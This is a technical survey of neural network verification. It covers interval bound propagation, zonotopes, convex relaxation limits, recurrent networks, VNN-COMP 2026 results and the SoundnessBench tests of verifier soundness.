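A network with d inputs and L hidden layers of n neurons has at most about n^(Ld) affine regions, so a program can solve the problem by listing them all in polynomial time if d and L are fixed. For an ACAS Xu network, however, n^(Ld) is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that listing the regions is essentially the best possible method in general, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, according to which 3SAT requires exponential time. Under this assumption, the exponent of n in the running time must grow in proportion to d, even for one hidden layer. If the depth can grow, deciding whether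 a network ever has a positive output is NP-hard even with a single input.

For one hidden layer, the proof uses a connection with zonotopes. Without biases, such a network computes a weighted sum of terms ReLU(a·x), and each term is the largest value of p·x for p on the segment from 0 to a. Adding the terms with positive weights therefore gives the largest value of p·x over a zonotope P, and the terms with negative weights similarly give a zonotope Q. The output is

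f(x) = max over p in P of p·x - max over q in Q of q·x.

It is nonpositive everywhere if and only if P lies inside Q. Deciding whether one zonotope contains another is therefore as hard as this verification problem, even though each coordinate's range is easy to compute.

### Networks with nearly exact interval bounds

Two networks can compute the same function and still have very different interval bounds. Consider the function that equals 1 for negative x, falls to 0 at x = 1, and stays there. Two ways to write it are

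1 - ReLU(x) + ReLU(x - 1) and ReLU(1 - ReLU(x)).

For x in [0, 2], IBP gives [-1, 2] for the first network and the exact range, [0, 1], for the second. In the first network, one neuron raises the output and the other lowers it. The second network cuts off impossible values during the computation.

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved that a good version always exists, up to a small error. Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded set, and choose any δ > 0. There is a ReLU network such that, for every box B in the set on which f has range [l, u], the IBP range I of the network satisfies

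[l + δ, u - δ] ⊆ I ⊆ [l - δ, u + δ].

The same network works for every box. The range I is sound for the network, but it can miss up to δ of the range of f at each end, because the network only approximates f.

The proof cuts the graph of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. Each slice has a small network that outputs about 1 where f is above the slice and 0 where f is below it, and clips its output to [0, 1]. The sum of these outputs, scaled by δ/2, approximates f. IBP gives exactly [1, 1] for a slice if f is well above it throughout B, and [0, 0] if f is well below it throughout B. For each remaining slice, the interval is at most [0, 1]. The outputs all rise and fall with f, so their lowest values occur together, and so do their highest. Adding their intervals therefore causes little of the excess seen in the example network, and each endpoint is off by at most the height of two slices.

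The construction places small bumps on a fine grid over the input space to detect where f is above a slice. The number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the theorem does not provide a usable network for images. It also doesn't show that training can find one.

Wang and colleagues extended the theorem to most common activations, including tanh and sigmoid. Their proof requires only that the activation can be used to build an increasing function that levels off on both sides. For ReLU, ReLU(1 - ReLU(-x)) is such a function. They also connected the theorem with their hardness result. If we could efficiently convert any given network into one with nearly exact interval bounds, we could solve 3SAT efficiently by running IBP on the new network. The theorem guarantees that such networks exist, but no efficient general method can construct them unless P = NP.

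Both proofs use exact real arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) gives constructions of this type for networks whose additions and multiplications are rounded.

### Limits of interval analysis

Nearly exact bounds are possible for every continuous function, but exact bounds are not always possible. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, gave an example with three data points. The network must have a positive output at 0 and negative outputs at -2 and 2, and must keep the correct sign when the input moves by any amount less than 1, half the distance between neighbouring points. A network with one hidden layer can do this, but for every ReLU network that does, there is some radius below 1 at which IBP cannot prove it.

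Such a network must be positive on one side of the input 1 and negative on the other, so its output at 1 is 0, and the same is true at -1. The two inputs start with different values and end with the same one, so the difference between them disappears at some step. Suppose that step adds two numbers, (p, q) for one input and (p', q') for the other, and the two sums are equal. Interval arithmetic treats the two numbers as independent, so it includes the midpoint of these pairs, which also has that sum. The midpoint lies strictly inside the ranges, so it is still included if we shrink the input interval slightly. The IBP bounds therefore still include 0 on an interval strictly inside (-1, 1), where the true output is positive. Mirman and colleagues turned this idea into a proof by induction over the network's operations. The argument also works for other increasing activations, but not for activations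 such as the absolute value.

The impossibility result does not contradict the existence theorem. For the function 1 - |x|, which is at least 0.01 on [-0.99, 0.99], the existence theorem provides a network whose IBP bounds on every box are within 0.005 of the true range. These bounds prove that the network's output is positive up to radius 0.99. A different network can do the same for radius 0.999. The impossibility result only rules out a single network that works for every radius below 1.

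Mirman and colleagues present their result as an explanation for the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy in image classification. The three-point theorem alone cannot explain a large gap, because it allows a proof for 99% of the radius. The gap could also come from the size of the networks required and the difficulty of finding them by training.

The limit is stronger for networks with one hidden layer. Suppose points lie two units apart on a line, with outputs alternating between 1 and -1, and IBP must prove that the sign stays the same within a distance α of each point. No network with one hidden layer can meet this requirement for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, which is nine points for α = 0.5. Once a neuron has switched on, its slope continues indefinitely, and neurons that switch on further along the line must cancel it to reverse the function's direction. IBP adds the absolute values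 of these slopes, so its interval becomes wide enough to include zero near one end of the row. Deeper networks can avoid this accumulation by clipping their intermediate results.

### Relaxing one neuron at a time

Linear bounds keep the relations between neurons that IBP discards, but they also have a limit. Because the triangle is the smallest convex set around a ReLU graph, no method that encloses each neuron separately in a convex set can be tighter than a linear program over all the triangles if both use the same neuron ranges. Salman and colleagues set out this limit, now called the single-neuron convex barrier, in 2019 and found that even the best triangle bounds left a substantial gap to the exact answer on many networks. In the example network, no single-neuron method can improve on [-2.5, 2.5] for y1 or [0, 5] for y2. Semidefinite bounds can improve on these ranges because they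 also use products of variables.

A better way of writing the network can sometimes remove the excess, but not always. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, studied the maximum of two inputs, which we can write as

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x - y).

A ReLU network can compute max(x, y) as y + ReLU(x - y). If both inputs lie in [0, 1], x - y lies in [-1, 1], and the triangle relaxation gives ReLU(x - y) ≤ (x - y + 1)/2. The upper bound on max(x, y) is then (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, although the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network for max(x, y) has exact triangle bounds on every box.

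The proof uses a small region around a point on the line x = y, chosen so that each neuron either doesn't switch there or switches exactly on that line. Within this region, we can simplify the network to a linear function plus one multiple of ReLU(x - y) without loosening its triangle bounds. If the network computes the maximum, the simplified network must be y + ReLU(x - y), whose triangle bounds are loose. Evaluating the maximum at two corners of the box gives its exact range without any relaxation, because the maximum never decreases in either input.

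The limits are weaker for networks with only one input. The table lists the piecewise linear functions for which some network has exact bounds on every interval.

| Method | Increasing or decreasing | Convex | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Yes | No | No |
| Linear bounds, fixed lower slope | Yes | Yes | Open in 2023 |
| Triangles | Yes | Yes | Open in 2023 |
| All neurons in a layer together | Yes | Yes | Yes |

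Triangle bounds also allow more freedom in how to build the network. A convex function with k bends needs one neuron per bend, and each neuron can switch on to the left or to the right of its bend. Triangle bounds are exact for all 2ᵏ arrangements, while linear bounds with a fixed lower slope of 0 are exact for only one.

### Relaxing neurons together

A joint relaxation encloses several neurons in one convex set and so keeps relations between them. For example, the maximum of two inputs x and y in [0, 1] equals y + ReLU(x - y). Both x - y and 0 are at most 1 - y, so ReLU(x - y) ≤ 1 - y, and adding y gives the exact upper bound of 1. The triangle relaxation cannot include this inequality because the inequality involves y as well as the neuron's own input, x - y.

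If a network has one hidden layer, relaxing the whole layer jointly always gives exact ranges. The output is a linear function of the hidden values, and a linear function has the same maximum over a set as over its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. For the example network, this gives [-2, 2] and [0, 4].

With two hidden layers, the result can be loose again. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give an example with one input x in [-1, 1]. The first layer computes u1 = ReLU(x + 1) and u2 = ReLU(x). As x increases, the point (u1, u2) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). The rest of the network computes

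2·|u1 - 1| + 2·|u2 - 0.5|,

using two ReLUs for each absolute value. The true minimum is 1. But the convex hull of the path contains the point (1, 0.5), where the expression is 0. No later layer can exclude this point, because a sound relaxation of the later layers has to allow every point that the first layer's relaxation passes on. Even the best possible layer-by-layer relaxation therefore gives a lower bound of 0 or less. Multiplying the output weights by a constant makes this excess as large as we like.

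Relaxing several consecutive layers together does not solve the problem in general. Mao and colleagues insert layers that pass their inputs on unchanged, which moves the two parts of the network too far apart for the relaxation to connect them. This construction defeats any method that relaxes a fixed fraction of the layers at a time, even 99%. Relaxing all the layers at once gives exact bounds, but it requires finding the convex hull of the graph of the whole network, which already contains those bounds. Similar results hold for sigmoid and tanh, and the proofs have been formalised in Lean.

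Rewriting the network can restore exactness for a chosen input set. Mao and colleagues prove this by adding layers that clip the output to its true range. In the example network, we could replace y1 by

2 - ReLU(4 - ReLU(y1 + 2)),

which changes nothing because y1 always lies in [-2, 2]. The clipping requires us to know the exact range in advance, so it is not a practical method. It also makes IBP exact on that one rectangle, so this result alone does not separate joint relaxations from simpler ones. The maximum function does, because one network for it has exact joint bounds on every box, while no network has exact triangle bounds on every box.

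Splitting the problem into parts is the more practical way to get exact answers. Mao and colleagues showed that branch and bound never needs more parts to find exact ranges with the best layer-by-layer relaxation than with single-neuron relaxations, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. Their comparison assumes that the single-neuron version keeps splitting until every neuron in each part is stable. A verifier that only has to prove a property can usually stop earlier, and the layer-by-layer relaxation takes longer to compute for each part, so using fewer parts may not save time.

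### When intervals or zonotopes must be tighter

Neither zonotopes nor intervals always give tighter bounds. In the example network, the zonotope gave a narrower range for y1 but a looser lower bound for y2. We can still state conditions under which one is at least as tight as the other.

If every neuron is stable in the zonotope analysis, the zonotope's output ranges are exact, so IBP cannot be tighter. The zonotope's ranges are also never looser than IBP's if it uses slope λ = 0 for every unstable neuron. Each such neuron then gets the range [0, u], just as in IBP, and shared noise symbols can only tighten the sums in later layers. DeepZ's usual slope does not guarantee this, because its parallelogram includes negative values.

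IBP is exact on every box if we can label each input, neuron and output plus or minus so that weights between equal labels are never negative and weights between opposite labels are never positive. Setting every plus input to its upper limit and every minus input to its lower limit brings every plus neuron to its IBP upper bound and every minus neuron to its IBP lower bound. The opposite corner of the box gives the other bounds. Zonotopes cannot be tighter for such a network. ReLU(1 - ReLU(x)) satisfies the condition, but the example network doesn't, because x1 raises both h1 and h2, which have opposite effects on y1.

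A linear program over triangles is never looser than IBP or DeepZ if it also computes the neuron ranges. This is because the triangle lies inside both IBP's box and DeepZ's parallelogram, and tighter ranges in one layer can only shrink the triangles in the next.

The signs of the weights matter most when a network applies many maps in sequence. Xie and Alanwar (2026) studied recurrent networks, which update a state each time they read a new input, in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*. For linear updates with known matrices, they proved that boxes add no excess over time if the matrices are diagonal or have no negative entries. With other matrices, the wrapping effect can make the box grow without limit while the true state stays bounded. In one of their examples, each step rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees, shrinks it by 15%, and adds a new disturbance of size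 up to ε. The state stays within 4.7ε of the origin, but after 50 steps the IBP box has a radius above 20,000ε. A zonotope would avoid this growth but gain a generator at every step.

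## How the width, dimension and correlation of the inputs affect accuracy

Ramon Moore described the wrapping effect in 1966. For decades it mainly concerned people who solve differential equations, because their programs enclose the state of a system again at every time step. In 1992, Rudolf Lohner published a method in which the enclosing box rotates with the solution, and in 1998 Wolfgang Kühn used zonotopes for the same purpose. In neural networks too, a method's accuracy can range from exact to useless depending on the input set.

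### Width

At an unstable ReLU neuron, a zonotope adds a noise symbol with coefficient μ = -lu/(2(u - l)). Let the neuron's input range have centre m and radius r, so that l = m - r and u = m + r. The neuron is unstable when r exceeds the absolute value of m, and then

μ = (r² - m²)/(4r).

When a neuron's input range is too narrow to cross zero, the neuron is stable and adds no error. So if no neuron's input is exactly zero at the centre of the input set, the zonotope's ranges are exact when the set is small enough. As the set widens, more neurons become unstable, and the error each one adds grows towards a quarter of the radius of its input range.

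Suppose the first input of the example network lies within r of 1 and the second within r of 0. Each hidden neuron then receives values between 1 - 2r and 1 + 2r, so both neurons are stable up to r = 0.5. The table gives the range of y2.

| r | Exact | Zonotope | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | [1.5, 2.5] | [1.5, 2.5] | [1, 3] |
| 0.5 | [1, 3] | [1, 3] | [0, 4] |
| 1 | [0, 4] | [0, 4.5] | [0, 6] |
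| 2 | [0, 6] | [-1.25, 7.5] | [0, 10] |

At r = 2, the zonotope's range is 46% wider than the true range. At r = 0.5, the IBP range is twice as wide as the true range, and shrinking r further does not improve the ratio. This is because IBP loses the cancellations between layers even when the box is small enough for every ReLU to act linearly. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measures how well a network suits IBP by its local tightness, which is the exact width divided by the IBP width as the box shrinks to a point. Here the local tightness is 0.5.

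Narrowing the input box does not improve the zonotope's relative accuracy either if the box is centred on (0, 0), where both neurons are at their bend. The network has no biases, so scaling the box by any factor scales every exact and computed range by the same factor.

Smooth activations such as tanh are never exactly linear, but their error shrinks faster as the interval narrows. If the second derivative is below M in absolute value, the chord construction adds a noise symbol with a coefficient of at most M·r²/2. For tanh, the coefficient is 0.039 on [0.5, 1.5] and 0.010 on [0.75, 1.25], so halving the width cuts the error to about a quarter.

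In *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024) varied the input radius around points close to a boundary between two classes in image classifiers. They bounded the class probabilities with IBP and with affine arithmetic. For ordinarily trained networks, the IBP intervals covered the whole range from 0 to 1 at fairly small radii, while affine arithmetic still gave informative intervals at larger radii. On the medium and large MNIST networks, the affine intervals were close to the ranges found from 1,000 random samples. IBP training narrowed the gap between the two methods, and a larger training radius narrowed it further.

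Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, measured the effect of input width on networks that approximate sin x + 0.3·sin 3x + 0.05x. When they increased the input radius by a factor of 100 for networks with eight layers, the ratio of the zonotope's width to the input radius grew twelvefold.

Zonotope and CROWN bounds also become looser as the network gets deeper. At a fixed radius of 0.05, the zonotope's range was 8% wider than the sampled range with two layers and 44% wider with eight. CROWN's range was 7% wider with two layers and 26% wider with eight, while α-CROWN's stayed within 0.4% of the sampled range at every depth.

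Their own method builds the network as a difference g - h of two subnetworks whose weights are all non-negative. Neither g nor h ever decreases, so for x between l and u the output lies in

[g(l) - h(u), g(u) - h(l)].

IBP gives the same interval for such a network, because it is exact on each subnetwork and loses precision only in the subtraction. Fingerhut and colleagues proved that for a single input, the width of this interval is at least the function's total variation, the sum of all its rises and falls. For example, 1 - |x - 1| rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on [0, 2]. Its range has width 1, but no bound of this form can be narrower than 2. On [0, 1] the function only rises, and a suitable choice of g and h gives the exact range. Widening an input interval therefore makes this method less precise when the wider interval includes a new turning point.

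### Dimension and shape

If each of the n inputs to a linear neuron, w·x + b, can move independently by up to ε, the input set is a box and the neuron's value can move by up to ε·Σ|w_j|. If the input vector can instead move by a Euclidean distance of up to ε, the set is a ball and the value can move by at most ε·√(Σw_j²). The two bounds are equal if only one weight is nonzero. If all weights have the same size, the bound for the box is √n times as large.

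Krukowski and colleagues calculated that, for a weight vector of length 1 with a random direction, Σ|w_j| averages about √(2n/π). With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, this is about 22, so a typical neuron's range is 22 times as wide for the box as for the ball. Neither range contains any excess. The box's range is wider because the box is a much larger set, with corners 28ε from its centre. Excess arises if the real input set is the ball and we enclose it in the box. With ten inputs, the ball fills only 0.25% of the box.

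IBP repeats this enclosure at every layer. Krukowski and colleagues analysed a stack of k random n × n orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a set without changing its size. For an input box of radius 1, the true range of each output has a radius of about √(2n/π) for any k, while the IBP radius is about (2n/π)^(k/2). With five layers of 100 neurons each, IBP overestimates the range by a factor of about 4,000.

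Mao and colleagues found the same pattern in linear networks with random initial weights. The effect of one input on one output is a sum over all paths between them. In a two-layer network with n hidden neurons, the absolute value of this sum grows like √n because the terms have random signs, while IBP uses the sum of the absolute values, which grows like n. Tightness, the ratio of the first to the second, therefore falls as 1/√n. It also falls exponentially with depth.

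IBP is exact on every box only if no paths cancel. In a two-layer linear network with d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, this means that only 2d - 1 of the d² signs in the overall matrix can be chosen freely. For d = 100, that is 199 out of 10,000.

Many input sets vary in far fewer directions than there are inputs. Suppose every pixel of an MNIST image brightens or darkens by the same unknown amount t, between -δ and δ. A zonotope represents this set exactly with one generator. The value of a neuron with pixel weights w_j moves by at most δ·|Σw_j|, compared with δ·Σ|w_j| if the pixels vary independently. For random weights centred on zero, the first bound is on average 28 times smaller. The narrower ranges make fewer neurons unstable, and a verifier that needs to split the set can divide one interval of t instead of 784 pixel intervals.

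The number of inputs is by itself a poor predictor of how loose a bound will be. Fingerhut and colleagues tested this with a function in which only the first two inputs have a nonlinear effect and all inputs add a small linear term. When every input varied by 0.5, the zonotope was 1.65 times as wide as the sampled range with two inputs and 1.77 times as wide with 20. With ten inputs, of which only the first two varied, the ratio was 1.55.

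The ratio jumped to 152 with 50 varying inputs and 360 with 100, but these two figures are poor evidence about the effect of dimension. In both cases at least one of the five trained networks fitted the function badly, and Fingerhut and colleagues exclude such cases from their comparisons in the appendix. Sampling also exaggerates the ratio when there are many inputs. The 800 random samples used here would typically cover only about a quarter of the true range of a linear function of 100 inputs with random weights.

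The direction of a model's errors also matters. Wu and colleagues compared two ways to allow for errors in the predicted state of a quadrotor whose controller uses three linear safety scores. One bounds the error in each coordinate and adds up the worst cases, as for a box. The other measures the error along the direction of each score. The directional allowances were 1.6 to 3.7 times smaller, because errors in different coordinates partly cancelled. However, these allowances are 99.5% quantiles of observed errors, so they are not guaranteed bounds.

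### Two inputs on a line

In the original example, x1 and x2 vary independently. Now suppose x1 is always twice x2, so that x = (2ε, ε) for a single ε between -1 and 1. Each input has the same interval as before, but the input set has shrunk from a rectangle to one of its diagonals. This restricts which values can occur together and does not involve probabilities.

The hidden neurons receive x1 - x2 = ε and x1 + x2 = 3ε. If ε is negative, both output zero. Otherwise h1 = ε and h2 = 3ε, so

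y1 = -2ε, y2 = 4ε.

The exact ranges are therefore y1 in [-2, 0] and y2 in [0, 4], and the reachable set is the line segment from (0, 0) to (-2, 4).

For the zonotope, the first neuron has range [-1, 1], which gives slope 0.5 and μ = 0.25. The second has range [-3, 3], which gives slope 0.5 and μ = 0.75. With new noise symbols ε3 and ε4,

h1 = 0.25 + 0.5·ε + 0.25·ε3,

h2 = 0.75 + 1.5·ε + 0.75·ε4,

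y1 = -0.5 - ε + 0.25·ε3 - 0.75·ε4,

y2 = 1 + 2·ε + 0.25·ε3 + 0.75·ε4.

Adding the absolute coefficients gives y1 in [-2.5, 1.5] and y2 in [-2, 4].

If IBP starts from the intervals for x1 and x2, it cannot represent the link between them, so it returns [-3, 3] and [0, 6] as before. We can keep the link by treating ε as the network's only input and merging the map from ε to (x1, x2) into the first layer. The hidden intervals are then [0, 1] and [0, 3], and the output ranges are [-3, 1] and [0, 4].

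| Method | y1 | y2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | [-2, 0] | [0, 4] |
| IBP from x1 and x2 | [-3, 3] | [0, 6] |
| IBP from ε | [-3, 1] | [0, 4] |
| Zonotope | [-2.5, 1.5] | [-2, 4] |
| Linear bounds, optimised slopes | [-2, 0.5] | [0, 4] |

The zonotope's range for y1 is 4 wide, down from 5 for the full rectangle, while the true range is 2 wide, down from 4. The bound is therefore tighter, but it is now twice the true width instead of 1.25 times. The benefit is clearer in the zonotope's area, which falls from 30.5 to 7.5.

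As on the full rectangle, the remaining excess comes from the separate error symbols. Here, solving the equations for h1 and h2 gives ε3 = ε4 = 2|ε| - 1, so both errors depend on ε in the same way. If we used one symbol for both, the error terms in y1 would partly cancel and the range of y1 would be [-2, 1].

Splitting works especially well on a set that varies in only one direction. If we split the range of ε at zero, both neurons are stable in each half, and the zonotope gives the exact ranges. On the full rectangle, one split at x1 = 0 leaves both neurons unstable in both halves.

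### Pairs of nearby inputs

Some properties compare two runs of the same network, such as the property that any two inputs differing by at most δ in each coordinate receive the same class. The two inputs are strongly linked, and a useful bound has to keep track of this link throughout the network.

Bounding two runs of the network separately ignores the correlation between their inputs. In the example network, the zonotope's range for y1 is [-2.5, 2.5], so subtracting two separate ranges allows a difference of up to 5. But if the two inputs differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate, the first layer's values differ by at most 0.2. A ReLU never increases a difference, so this gives a bound of 0.4 on the difference in y1, whose true maximum is 0.2.

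*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* therefore uses a zonotope for each run and a third for their difference. The symbols for the inputs must be chosen carefully. Suppose one input coordinate, called x in the first run and y in the second, lies in [0, 1], with x and y at most 0.1 apart. If x and y share all their symbols, their difference is always zero, which is unsound because it leaves out possible pairs. If they have separate symbols, the difference can be anything from -1 to 1. If they share symbols but y also has a separate term of 0.1, the difference is right but y can range from -0.1 to 1.1.

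The solution is to give both a large shared term and a small separate one:

x = 0.5 + 0.45·s0 + 0.05·s1,

y = 0.5 + 0.45·s0 + 0.05·s2.

Both values stay in [0, 1], and their difference, 0.05·(s1 - s2), stays in [-0.1, 0.1]. Every permitted pair can also be represented this way, because we can choose s0 so that the shared part is as close as possible to the midpoint of x and y, and both values then lie within 0.05 of it.

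The third zonotope is necessary because each run adds its own ReLU errors. For a neuron with range [-1, 1], each run adds a symbol with coefficient 0.25, so subtracting the two runs leaves a possible difference of 0.5 even if the inputs are identical. Tracking the difference directly gives zero in that case. If the verifier needs to split the set, it splits the range of a symbol, because dividing the input range for both runs together would miss pairs with one input on each side of the cut.

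A tool based on this method, TwoSafe, tested whether all inputs within δ of a confidently classified input receive the same class. For a network that recognises human activities from 561 sensor inputs and has 500 ReLU neurons, the proof took 1.4 seconds with δ = 0.001 and a confidence threshold of 60%. On an ACAS Xu network with five inputs, the tool produced no result within two hours at that threshold, and at 70% it needed 6,742 seconds. The activity network was trained with a penalty on large weights, which helps verification, and the ACAS Xu network is deeper. Wider input sets made the activity network harder to verify. With δ = 0.01, the tool proved the property only at a threshold of 99% and ran out of time or memory at the four lower thresholds.

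### Feedback loops and long sequences

When a network controls a physical system, its output affects its own next input. Suppose the system moves from state x to x + u, and the controller sets u = -0.5x, so the state halves at every step. If one tool bounds u and another adds that interval to the interval for x, the calculation ignores the dependence of u on x. A state in [-1, 1] then gives u in [-0.5, 0.5] and a computed next state in [-1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps the computed radius is about 58, while the true radius is about 0.001.

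Trapiello and colleagues describe this problem in methods that chain one tool for the network with another for the physical system. Their own method keeps the same noise symbols throughout the loop, so when u = −0.5x, x + u remains 0.5x. Order reduction limits the number of symbols but loses some of the dependencies between variables. Large sets of initial states also loosen the output bounds.

Recurrent networks raise the same difficulty. In the diagonal case, where boxes add no excess over time, each new token (a word or part of a word) changes a state value h to a·h + v. If a is known and lies between 0 and 1, and v is known to within q, the interval radius changes from r to a·r + q. As the sequence gets longer, the radius converges to q/(1 - a), which is 10q when a = 0.9. Xie and Alanwar extended this calculation to state-space models such as Mamba, in which the network computes a from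 the input, so a is uncertain too.

Experiments tested the theory on small models that classify film reviews, with neutral text placed before each review. Looseness was defined as the drop in classification margin under interval bound propagation (IBP) divided by the drop that the model's gradient predicts for tiny changes. In ten models with non-negative multipliers a, increasing the neutral text from 256 to 4,096 tokens multiplied the median looseness by between 0.69 and 1.06. The looseness was large, from 508 to 178,000, because IBP loses precision within each step. Certified training reduced it to about 2.

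Other models rotate their state as well as shrinking it. With boxes, the looseness of the bounds for two such models averaged about 10⁶⁵ even without extra text. Xie and Alanwar replaced each box with a disk, which keeps its shape when it rotates. The looseness then stayed between 5,200 and 6,200 at every text length, including the infinite limit. They proved that, for a fixed rotation and shrinkage, the disk's radius is at most π/2 times the smallest possible radius.

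The third group, LSTM and GRU networks, controls its memory with gates that depend on the previous state, and even a tiny input width can lead to a useless bound. Xie and Alanwar constructed an LSTM whose true states stay within a range proportional to the input radius, while its IBP interval grows to a width of at least 0.94 for every positive radius. Narrowing the input set only delays this growth, by a number of steps that rises with the logarithm of the factor by which the set is narrowed.

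The trained LSTM and GRU models behaved similarly. The test changed one token at a chosen distance from the end of the text and measured the certified radius, which is the largest change for which a method could still certify the classification. With IBP, this radius fell to about a ten-thousandth of its last-token value within 16 steps of the end, and IBP certified nothing at 128 steps or more.

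Zonotopes lasted for more steps. When the order reduction kept 2,048 symbols, they retained at least a tenth of the initial radius on most reviews up to 128 steps for the GRU and 512 for the LSTM. With fewer symbols, they did so for fewer steps. CROWN also retained a tenth of the radius at 64 steps on every review tested, but each bound took nearly three minutes.

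## Testing the verifiers, 2020 to 2026

A soundness theorem covers a verifier's algorithm, but the program that implements it may contain coding errors and has to round its numbers. The theorem also doesn't show how large a network the program can handle. Researchers therefore compare verifiers on shared benchmarks and, more recently, on networks built to expose false proofs.

### How the competition works

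In the yearly VNN-COMP contest, each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which usually add up to at most six hours. In 2026, tools had 116 seconds for each of the 186 ACAS Xu instances, some of which originally took days. All tools run on rented machines of equal cost.

According to Ladner and colleagues, a correct answer earns 10 points, no answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. Tools get no bonus for finishing before the time limit. The organisers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100 points.

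The organisers often don't know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply the violating input, and the organisers run the network on it. If nobody finds a counterexample, a claimed proof counts as correct.

Rounding complicates this check. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small amount, so two tools could give opposite answers and both count as correct. Since 2026, the counterexample's input has to meet its conditions exactly. If the output misses its conditions by at most 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers do not penalise a tool that claimed to have proved there was none.

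### Results in 2026

Thirteen tools competed in the main track, which had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances. The table shows seven of the tools. Wrong answers include violations reported without a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Main bounding method | Score (maximum 2,400) | Instances solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Backward linear bounds | 2,344.0 | 93.8% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | Zonotopes, star sets and linear bounds | 2,278.6 | 92.1% | 0 |
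| PyRAT | Zonotopes | 1,813.6 | 79.4% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | Linear bounds | 1,725.5 | 78.2% | 94 |
| NNV | Star sets | 1,149.5 | 59.0% | 0 |
| CORA | Zonotopes | 1,055.5 | 52.7% | 1 |
| SuperSimple | Linear bounds, no splitting | 665.3 | 46.0% | 14 |

Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. NeuralSAT lost third place because of wrong answers, which reduced its score to zero on two benchmarks where its correct answers alone would have earned 89 and 51 points. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, proved 544 properties. α,β-CROWN, which also splits the problem into smaller ones and had a graphics processor, proved 1,982.

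The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties and PyRAT proved 15. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. No tool proved any property of three traffic-sign networks with fewer than 2 million parameters each, whose weights are mostly restricted to 1 and -1.

Zonotopes did as well as linear bounds on small networks with few inputs. PyRAT and α,β-CROWN both solved every ACAS Xu instance, and CORA solved all but two. On three benchmarks with larger image networks, the zonotope verifiers, PyRAT and CORA, did worse than α,β-CROWN. CORA solved no instances in any of the three. PyRAT proved 88 properties to α,β-CROWN's 127 on CIFAR-100, 75 to 139 on TinyImageNet, and 6 to 27 on a set of difficult networks from certified training.

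These results compare whole tools, which also differ in how they split problems and search for counterexamples. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the first two benchmarks and used CROWN to train the CIFAR-100 networks, which may favour linear bounds. Someone else proposed the third benchmark, which shows the widest gap.

### Planted counterexamples

The competition can expose a false proof only if someone finds a counterexample. On a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image network, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances in 2026, while the next best tool proved 123. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT got full points. Its answers may be right, but the benchmark's proposers had already removed most images on which an attack succeeded, so a false proof would be hard to detect. In 2023, the verifier Marabou also reported proofs for every instance of this benchmark. *SoundnessBench*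 (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) recounts that those proofs later turned out to be unsound.

A tool can also earn the points meant for proofs by sampling. SobolBox correctly reported "no violation" on 115 ACAS Xu instances without proving any of them. On a benchmark of image generators, two wrong answers reduced its score to zero.

Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by planting counterexamples. For each chosen input box, they pick a random point near the edge and train the network to misclassify it by a small margin while resisting attacks everywhere else in the box. They discard every planted point that strong attacks can find, which left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. In the two networks they examined, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 from an input that the network classifies correctly. The benchmark also includes boxes without a planted point, so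 that developers can't assume that every property is false.

The test exposed errors in three established verifiers. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both falsely reported proofs for all ten planted cases on two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values by its mean. The library they share computed wrong bounds, without warning, when neighbouring windows overlapped. The developers have since fixed this error. The 2023 version of Marabou falsely reported proofs for all ten cases on a tanh network and for 19 of 20 on two vision transformers. Its developers suspected the connection to an external optimiser but did not find the cause.

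No tool made a false claim on the fully connected networks or on the ReLU convolutional networks without average pooling. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a tool also passes the test if it runs out of time, and most tools gave no answer on most planted cases.

VNN-COMP now includes benchmarks with known answers. In the 2025 edition, according to Kaulen and colleagues, every SoundnessBench instance had a counterexample, so a verifier that claimed a proof probably had a bug. The 2026 version has 60 instances and mixes true and false properties. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on it and α,β-CROWN gave one. Another benchmark encodes 3SAT formulas with known answers as networks, much like the hardness proofs described earlier. Four tools solved all 100 of its instances, while SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers.

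### Why rounding can break a proof

Even a verifier without bugs usually proves a property of the network in real arithmetic, while the deployed program rounds after every operation. Suppose a neuron has three inputs equal to 1, with weights 16,777,216, 1 and -16,777,216. The exact weighted sum is 1. But just above 16,777,216 (2²⁴), 32-bit floating-point numbers can represent only even integers, so a program that adds from left to right rounds 16,777,217 to 16,777,216 and returns 0. If it adds the two large terms first, it returns 1. With 64-bit numbers, both orders give 1.

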